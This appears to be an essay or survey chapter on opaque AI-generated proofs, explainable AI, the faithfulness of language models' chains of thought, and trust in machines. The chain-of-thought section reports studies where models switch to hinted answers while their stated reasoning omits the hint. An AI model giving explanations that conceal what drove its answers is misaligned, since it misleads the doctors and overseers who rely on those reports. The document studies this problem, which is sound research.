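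De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, develop Thurston's view into a distinction between logical and intelligible proofs. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. An enormous logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could construct it without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

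That seems too strong. People asked whether a smooth flow can blow up, and now they know. A theorem can also be valuable to people who have no idea how to prove it. Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes puts a number $n$ through a series of quick trials. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every number that is not prime fails at least one of the first $2(\ln n)^2$ trials, which is about 106,000 for a number of 100 digits. For fifty years, that guarantee and many other theorems in number theory depended on this unproved hypothesis. They all became unconditional in November, before anyone understood the proof. Thurston began his career believing that people wanted "powerful proven theorems" to apply to further questions, and he never denied that they want those too.

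The Navier–Stokes answer is less useful as a premise. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do, so an answer would not radically change their work. Mathematicians cared about the problem mainly because they expected to learn from solving it, and Tao feared that a solution generated mostly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made Andrew Wiles's proof important. Wiles used a link between two distant areas of mathematics that has had many applications, while the theorem itself has few.

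An opaque proof is therefore most valuable when people were waiting to use the theorem, and least valuable when they chose the problem for what they would learn by solving it.

Thurston wrote his essay partly in self-defence, which readers often forget, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that one of his great theorems came with "beautiful but insufficient hints" instead of a full published proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied to his essay that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should not generalise from his own experience. One of Thurston's examples soon gave them some support. He had praised how quickly experts accepted Wiles's proof on the basis of its main ideas, but the proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor did not repair until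 September 1994. Lean would have caught the gap. The 17.4 million lines have the opposite defect, because they leave no doubt about the theorem but give readers hardly any ideas.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls this an "understanding debt" and gives a practical reason to reduce it, which is that nobody can apply an idea to the next problem until somebody understands it. This was true in 1994 but is doubtful now. Another AI system could take a technique from the Lean files and use it without any person understanding it. If that becomes routine, the supply of theorems will no longer depend on human understanding, and Thurston's defenders will have to argue that understanding is worth having for its own sake. I find no proof of that in these writings, but most people who have finally seen why a theorem is true would readily agree.

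### Who loses what

Nobody seems to be wronged just because a theorem's proof is opaque. A patient can complain if a doctor operates based on a number no one can explain, since the number may be wrong and the patient bears the risk. An engineer who relies on a Lean-checked theorem exposes nobody to a comparable risk. If something is missing, it is an intellectual good, which people can lose without anyone treating them badly.

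The moral complaints of 2026 are about how people behaved around the machines: their haste, their handling of credit and their secrecy. These complaints would stand even if every machine wrote clear proofs. Tao (2026) noted on 8 September that outside events had forced Alpöge and Buckmaster to publish an earlier set of blowup results that day, before they had finished rewriting the AI's arguments. In a passage reproduced on Willison's weblog, Tao warns that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to "flatten" it. Mathematicians would then do better to keep promising ideas secret, which would reverse centuries of open science.

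The loss is also professional, and it falls mostly on young mathematicians. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, planned a small survey of their own department, but it spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that 9 per cent said it had risen and 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet DeepTech reports that over 60 per cent paid for subscriptions themselves.

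Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its 372 results, and all answered before the Riemann proof, so they may be more worried now. But *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) points out that they were volunteers and not a representative sample. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. The respondents also reported their expectations during one turbulent autumn, and some of them will stay in mathematics. Older mathematicians have less to fear. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career".

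### Can people catch up?

Explaining a proof later can repair the intellectual loss, and in some cases it already has. The Euler proof is readable, and Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified the spanning-tree argument before they posted it. Buckmaster explained the key ideas of the September results to Tao by phone, which Tao found a refreshing change from communicating through AI. Three days after the Riemann proof passed verification in Lean, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open collaboration of many mathematicians, to produce a version that people can read.

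Machines can help with this work, as Astra helped Moshkovitz. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such help because readers want to know why the theorem is true, and they can test an explanation of that themselves, even if it doesn't describe how the machine found the proof. A doctor who wants to know what led a language model to recommend radiotherapy can't test the model's explanation this way.

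But some proofs remain unexplained for a long time. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians are still looking for one that explains why four colours are enough. Aaronson expects people to take years to understand the Riemann proof, and AI systems will keep producing new results in the meantime. Explaining somebody else's proof also brings little reward, since universities don't count it as a theorem when they decide whom to hire. Collas (2026) describes proofs as the residue of mathematics and shared understanding as its product, and asks whether anyone will keep paying for that understanding now that proofs cost almost nothing to produce.

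As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up, and outsiders found his papers hard to follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying it, although plenty of interesting questions remained, and Thurston believed that progress in neighbouring fields suffered as a result. He blamed the difficulty of his papers and the lack of credit left for anyone else. Most of the people who would have to read the 372 results and the 17.4 million lines are graduate students and postdocs, and most of those who answered the MIT survey were already less sure that they would stay.

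## Do the explanations that machines and people give show how they reasoned?

Unlike a mathematician reading a proof, a doctor who relies on the hospital's language model may need to know what led to its conclusion. Suppose the model recommends radiotherapy and cites the patient's weak lungs, but the recommendation actually depended on the patient's age. A doctor who believes that explanation will be wrong about what the model would recommend for a 78-year-old with healthy lungs. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the conclusion.

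How far an explanation can differ from the actual reasoning depends on how the explanation is produced. Some models are simple enough to read, so the model is its own explanation. For an opaque model, engineers can produce a post hoc explanation by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. A language model can also write out reasoning before it answers.

### Rules that a defendant can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use models they can read instead of explaining ones they can't. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, which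 use only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. A defendant who reads the rules knows exactly how the model reached its prediction, because the model consists only of those rules.

Short rules also leave less room for slips. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

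For a form with two entries it is about 0.02. Readers can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) write that deep networks tend to outperform more readable methods. Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must always be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions considerably.

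Much of this disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. Rudin's claim is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and past crimes. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, but argues that engineers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that could do the physics calculations GPT-6 Astra did. The case against COMPAS doesn't depend on these harder examples. If three rules predict as well as COMPAS does, the court gains nothing from keeping the tool secret, though secrecy does protect the seller's income.

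### Fitting an explanation afterwards

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a popular method of post hoc explanation. LIME describes how a model behaves around one case, not the model as a whole. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original.

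Take an invented patient who sneezes and has a headache, and an opaque model that puts the probability of flu at 0.90. With only two symptoms there are four possible versions of the patient:

| Sneezing | Headache | Opaque model's output | Weight in the fitting | Output of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
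| No | No | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.00 |

The fitted formula has the form $g = a + b\,s + c\,h$, where $s$ is 1 if the patient sneezes and $h$ is 1 if the patient has a headache. LIME chooses the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i - g_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the opaque model's output for version $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its weight. Here the answer is $a = 0$, $b = 0.58$ and $c = 0.28$. The doctor sees a small chart in which sneezing contributes 0.58 to the diagnosis and the headache 0.28.

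The chart ranks the symptoms correctly for this patient, but it can't show that the effect of a headache on the opaque model's output depends on whether the patient sneezes. For a patient who sneezes, a headache raises the output by 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.90. For one who doesn't, it raises the output by only 0.04. The chart's figure of 0.28 is a weighted average of the two, so it depends on the weights the engineer chose. If all four versions counted equally, the chart would give sneezing 0.52 and the headache 0.22, even though the opaque model hadn't changed. Real cases have too many features for LIME to try every combination, so it uses a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

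Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because if one matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. This goes too far, since an explanation can leave out details and still be true. If a model bases a diagnosis mostly on sneezing, a doctor who tells the patient so is correct. But Rudin is right that a model fitted to the original's outputs can match them closely while relying on different inputs. In US crime data, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A fitted model could therefore predict many of a tool's outputs with the rule "likely to be arrested because Black", even if the tool never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race. The tool's effect on Black defendants could still be unjust, but to correct it people need to know which inputs cause it.

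Highlighted images show which parts of a picture a network used, but not how it used them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky in which the highlights for "Siberian husky" look nearly the same as those for "transverse flute".

Post hoc explanations can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would have been less accurate on messages from elsewhere. LIME's explanation didn't have to be exactly right to be useful, because it identified words that the researchers could then check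 in the data. A defendant who is given a similar explanation usually has no data to check it against.

### Reasoning in words

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and since about 2023 researchers have tested whether it is accurate.

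In an influential early study from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A), then asked new questions. The models picked (A) too often and gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the pattern. Biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

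Unlike those models, the two that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 had been specially trained in reasoning. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was presumably the reason, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it.

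Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. A separate language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The figure ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. The models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

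The Anthropic study and Young's differ too much to show that models became three times as faithful in a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the first and 74.8 per cent in the second, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. Results also vary widely with the counting method, even on identical texts. For hints from a professor, the judge found acknowledgment in 53.9 per cent of cases, while a method that first searched for phrases like "the professor believes" and accepted any match found it in 97.3 per cent. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the same answer as the result of independent work.

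Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Leaving something out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation involves a huge number of small influences, and any account short enough to read has to leave most of them out. In tests on small models, they took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and replaced the whole text with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In those cases, the text had helped produce the answer.

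Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for several explanations. With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma model had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was a line of computer code or a pattern of black squares. They conclude that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

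This is a fair correction to the headline percentages, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the explanation. Suppose a doctor lists five symptoms that support a prescription and omits that a drug company's representative suggested it over lunch. Each symptom may have played a part, so nothing the doctor said is false. But the patient, who gets one explanation rather than sixteen, is still badly informed if the representative's suggestion decided the choice. In the hint experiments, researchers look at cases where adding the hint changed the answer, so the omitted influence probably mattered.

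Other evidence suggests that much of what decides a model's answer is sometimes in place before it writes out any steps. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs that look for patterns in a network's internal activity. Probes applied before the model had written a word predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. The written steps could still affect the answer.

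Researchers measure faithfulness in several other ways, which often disagree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this is because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so each measure depends on its own assumptions. A more practical approach is to ask whether an explanation predicts what the model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this on ordinary requests, with no planted hints. Gemma, for example, was asked to explain a short program containing this function:

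$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor \text{random} \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}.$$

With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the wrong range, usually 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

A hospital could examine its language model in the same way. If the model cites the bleeding risk from a blood-thinning drug, staff can delete the drug from a copy of the notes and run the model on that copy thirty more times. If it recommends radiotherapy as often as before, the drug probably wasn't decisive. The doctor can't discover this by reading the model's four paragraphs of explanation more carefully. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars, although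 their cases were not medical. A single deletion can mislead, because the bleeding risk may still have counted even if weak lungs would have been enough to produce the same recommendation.

To test tools that read a model's internal activity, Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Three leading interpretability tools didn't improve its predictions at all. They usually detected the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Training did help, and after practising on thousands of such experiments, models were noticeably better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, including in kinds of cases they had not practised on. Training them to give open explanations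 of their behaviour had mixed results.

### Stockings and photographs

People also misreport what influenced their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by applying common ideas about what would be a sensible reason, rather than by looking inward.

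In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on about 13 per cent of these trials, and on no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted suspicions mentioned later. On the rest, people explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

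These experiments show that a sincere, fluent and specific explanation can be false, and that the person giving it may have no way of telling. But they used quick choices with little at stake, so they don't show that a doctor who has spent a week comparing treatments is equally mistaken about the reasons for her choice.

### Do people ask too much of machines?

Zerilli and colleagues use such evidence to argue that people hold machines to a double standard. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant but may have reacted to the applicant's unshaven face, and nobody requires a brain scan to explain the decision. People accept what philosophers call practical reasons, which refer to beliefs and aims, such as the officer's belief that the applicant's income was too low and desire to avoid a default. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation for people affected by automated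 decisions, but they think a machine should usually have to give the same sort of reasons as a person, not an account of its internal workings.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports on a research team that thinks people overestimate how well they understand one another's decisions. The team warns that holding algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people could be "detrimental to social welfare". The magazine responds that this depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

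Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for holding machines to a higher standard than people. When Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people, one cause was reportedly software that relied heavily on a single sensor. The sensor failed and the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of practical reasons would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That explanation is accurate but does not help prevent another crash, because the fault was in the design. Engineers can inspect and change a design much more easily than anyone can inspect or rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for how machines decide than for how other people do, and that this justifies the higher standard.

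They also argue that some networks have no practical reasons to report. An image classifier may depend on a quantity such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x$ is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to it. A program that translates it into "the animal has floppy ears" may give a reason that the classifier never used.

The Boeing argument is convincing for investigators, who need to know the design, but it doesn't show that every passenger or patient does. Zerilli and colleagues could accept it as an exception for machines that have gone wrong. The argument about pixels shows that practical reasons are sometimes unavailable. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must then turn to the design, but a list of weights won't tell a patient much either. A better reason to hold machines to a higher standard is that we can test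 them in ways we can't test people. A hospital can rerun a model on a thousand altered sets of notes, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. If an easy test can show whether a stated reason made a difference, the hospital has little excuse for not running it, even if no doctor could pass the same test.

### Reasons as promises

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives a different argument for asking more of machines. When people give a reason for a past decision, they also commit themselves to acting on that reason in future, and others criticise them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter says that an applicant was rejected for lack of experience. Colleagues will object if the recruiter then hires someone equally inexperienced. The recruiter knows this, and so has a motive to act on the stated reason from then on, even if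 it was invented. A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such effect, because the model will go on deciding as before.

Peters finds support in the same experiments that seem to undermine people's explanations of their choices. In follow-up studies, people who had defended the swapped photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about which answer they had given. Many then defended the opposite view, and the change in their opinions was still detectable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

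These results show that explaining a choice can make people stick to it, but they don't quite support Peters's claim, because they don't show whether the participants also stuck to the reasons they gave. A better test would be whether someone who says "I chose her for the earrings" is swayed by earrings when choosing between two new faces. Peters also notes that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, which suggests that they mostly act in line with their stated reasons. But people can complain only about inconsistencies they notice, and a rejected applicant, for example, never sees the recruiter's other two hundred decisions.

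Commitment also does not help the person who has already received the false reason. If the recruiter turned the applicant down because of an accent but cited experience, sticking to that reason later may help the next applicant, but the rejected one has still been misled. In the political study, people became committed to views they had not held the week before. A doctor who became committed to an accidental misdiagnosis in the same way would make matters worse.

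Peters's contrast fits LIME better than it fits a language model. LIME can't change the classifier it describes. A language model produces its next words from the text so far, including its own written reasons, so those reasons can affect the rest of its answer, as Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with the three dots suggests. But when the doctor opens a new conversation about another patient, the reasons normally don't carry over. The training that Karvonen and colleagues tried changes a model's description of its behaviour to fit how it behaves. Peters's commitments work the other way, since the recruiter acts differently to keep to what was said.

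The effect Peters describes depends on other people as much as on the person giving the reasons. Colleagues remember what the recruiter said and hold the recruiter to it. A hospital could do something similar with a machine by recording the machine's reason for each recommendation, comparing similar cases every month and withdrawing the machine if the reasons don't match. The machine's reasons would then become a better guide to its later recommendations, even though it had made no promise to follow them.

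### Experts instead of ordinary people

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides should compare machines with human experts rather than with ordinary people. People expect a neighbour to explain a decision in terms they can follow, but they don't expect this of a specialist, whose reasoning takes years of training to understand fully. They still rely on meteorologists and structural engineers, often when lives are at stake, and this is usually reasonable. Society checks who is an expert through licences, professional bodies and the agreement of independent colleagues, and Ross suggests building similar checks for opaque machines.

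Ross proposes three questions to ask before using an opaque machine. Could the decision seriously affect anyone's welfare? If so, could a transparent process, human or machine, do the task equally well? If not, do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone? COMPAS appears to fail the test at the second question if Rudin is right about the three rules. A system that forecasts floods for a whole continent might pass. Ross expects the test to rule out many uses of opaque AI that already worry people, while allowing some that a general transparency requirement would forbid.

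A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but other surgeons can question it at a case conference and find the flaw. No such group can follow the tumour classifier, which weakens the comparison between machines and experts in an important respect. Ross proposes checking whether several independently built models agree, but agreement between models that nobody can follow is evidence about their answer, not their reasons. The comparison is therefore most helpful for deciding whether to believe a machine's conclusion. It doesn't show that the machine's explanation reflects how it reasoned, and it may make the explanation less necessary.

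### Catching the machine's mistakes

Even an unfaithful explanation might be worth having if it helped people notice when a machine was wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

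Greater acceptance of a machine's advice can raise overall accuracy even as users catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a machine is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations raise acceptance from 80 to 90 per cent for good and bad advice alike. The user now accepts 8 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy may rise if the user would otherwise have rejected those 8 and got them wrong, but the user now stops only 2 of the machine's 20 errors instead of 4. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the machine's mistakes has made the doctor worse at that job, and may not notice if it looks only at overall accuracy.

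Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because following a suggested path was much easier than solving the maze themselves. Explanations helped less when they were difficult to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so overreliance on AI is not inevitable.

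An explanation can show that a machine's answer is right without showing how the machine reached it. If a machine picks an exit from a maze and gives a path to it, the exit is right as long as the path crosses no walls, even if the machine found the exit another way. Most explanations of a diagnosis are harder to check. A highlighted patch on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the patch is cancer, which was the original problem.

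In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers to everyday questions, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources gave them something outside the model to check, and a contradiction was a fault they could see for themselves.

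## Is relying on an unexplained conclusion a form of trust?

A person who accepts a language model's answer without opening any of its sources is relying on the model. Many people would say the person also trusts it, and in 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission made "trustworthy AI" its goal. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call this trust, because trust is more than reliance and machines can only be relied on. The dispute bears on whom people blame when a machine is wrong. It also raises the more practical question of how much weight people should give their own opinion once they know the answer of a more accurate machine.

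### Kant's neighbours

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust someone can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". For Baier, this is because they count on that person's good will towards them, whereas Kant's neighbours counted only on his habits.

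*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers forgot Baier's words "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. Her milder phrase suits medicine better. A doctor who carelessly misreads a scan has not betrayed the patient, as a doctor who took a bribe would have, but the patient still has a complaint that Kant's neighbours would not have had.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses the distinction between trust and reliance to argue that nobody can trust a machine. People can be confident in a machine, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes, which are all parts of trust. But a lift that is out of order only disappoints the people waiting for it, without betraying them. Some theorists define trust as only a rational prediction that someone will do as expected, a definition machines can meet. Ryan replies that such a prediction is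 only reliance, and borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it without trusting him. Richer accounts of trust require either good will or a commitment that the trusted party can be blamed for breaking, and Ryan argues that AI is capable of neither.

Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), draws the same conclusion about medicine. On one account that Hatherley discusses, people rely on someone when they predict what that person will do, and trust someone when they judge that the person ought to do it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to leave again, but he doesn't trust her to. A man in pain who goes back to the doctor who has treated him for 15 years does trust that doctor. If an AI system misses a fatal illness,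 it makes no sense to say that the system failed in a duty. People instead hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible.

The requirement of good will is the weaker part of this argument. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that patients can trust a surgeon's professionalism without supposing that the surgeon cares about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. So good will seems neither necessary for trust nor enough to turn reliance into trust. Neither objection undermines the point about blame, since a surgeon who doesn't care about patients can still be held responsible for a mistake.

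### Keys, ropes and the ground

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys several replies to this argument from defenders of trust in AI. Georg Starke and colleagues credit machines with a minimal kind of agency. They compare AI to the Berlin key, which helps keep a building secure because its owner can't take it out of the lock without locking the door. But agency that even a key can have is too slight to make anything blameworthy. Other philosophers place the moral expectations on people. Nickel holds that users give a machine discretion over some matter, and that its designers have a duty to make it deserve that discretion. Sutrop holds that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who made it.

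Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust an object itself, even one that nobody designed. To trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, whereas on a pavement they can walk while thinking about something else. Similarly, a beginning climber may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still be unable to stop worrying. One training method has beginners jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. They rely on the rope from the first jump, but trust it only once they stop questioning it.

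Nguyen also has an answer to Baier's test. People say they feel betrayed by their memory or their shaking hands, though neither ever promised them anything. Nguyen's explanation is that they had made these things part of how they think and act, so the failure feels like a part of themselves turning against them. A car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing shelf, which is merely annoying because nobody had integrated it in this way.

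Nguyen presents this as an additional form of trust, not a replacement for the trust people have in one another, so it doesn't refute Ryan. A radiologist who has stopped questioning the classifier trusts it in Nguyen's sense, even though the classifier can't be blamed for anything. But Nguyen's account does undermine Ryan's claim that trust in AI is always misplaced. If a machine is reliable enough, a busy person can be right to stop questioning it, just as people are right not to test every paving stone.

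Nguyen also identifies a danger that we can easily miss if we ask only whether machines have motives. He calls people technologically gullible when they build new technology into their thinking too readily. The owner of a search engine, for example, can change how it directs users' attention without the users noticing. The classifier poses a similar risk. A climber can inspect an old rope for wear, but a software update may change the classifier without changing how it looks to the radiologist who has learned to stop checking it.

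### What hangs on the word

Ryan's main practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Durán and Pozzi report a warning from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that some companies will try to escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. Ryan would instead say that customers of an auction site rely on its algorithms and trust the company. This wording helps because it directs complaints to someone who can respond to them. But the choice of word has little effect by itself. A company can blame a "reliable" machine as easily as a "trustworthy" one, and a court can hold the company liable without deciding what trust is.

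Hatherley is more concerned about patients. If AI systems come to diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have to align their judgments with the machine's, and patients will depend on something they can't trust. Durán and Pozzi describe a related fear that talk of trusting AI will lead people to value doctors only for their accuracy, when machines may be more accurate.

How serious this loss would be depends on what the doctor still does. Hatherley accepts that little would change if AI became one more tool, like a stethoscope, whose readings the doctor interprets. Even a doctor who nearly always follows the machine can deserve trust for choosing one that has been properly tested and for noticing when a patient's case is unusual. A doctor who relays every output without reading it gives the patient much less reason for trust.

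### Replacing one's own reasons

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks how far people should defer to a machine more reliable than they are. One answer is preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities. Applied to AI, it would mean that a radiologist who knows a classifier is more reliable than she is should adopt its answer and disregard her own reading of the scan.

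The main argument for preemption is that if a machine is right more often than the radiologist, she will do best by always giving its answer. Whenever she overrides it with her own opinion, she risks replacing a better answer with a worse one.

Lange thinks that familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an opaque machine. A machine with an impressive record can look infallible, so its users may assume that it has already considered their reasons, though no authority considers everything. Users who see only an output also get none of the warning signs that human experts sometimes give by hesitating or contradicting themselves. And a doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis gets no others to replace them if the machine returns only a verdict.

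Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, on which the machine's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice, Lange proposes that people defer by default and reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the machine.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees with it.
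- The user has a reason that the machine plausibly did not consider.

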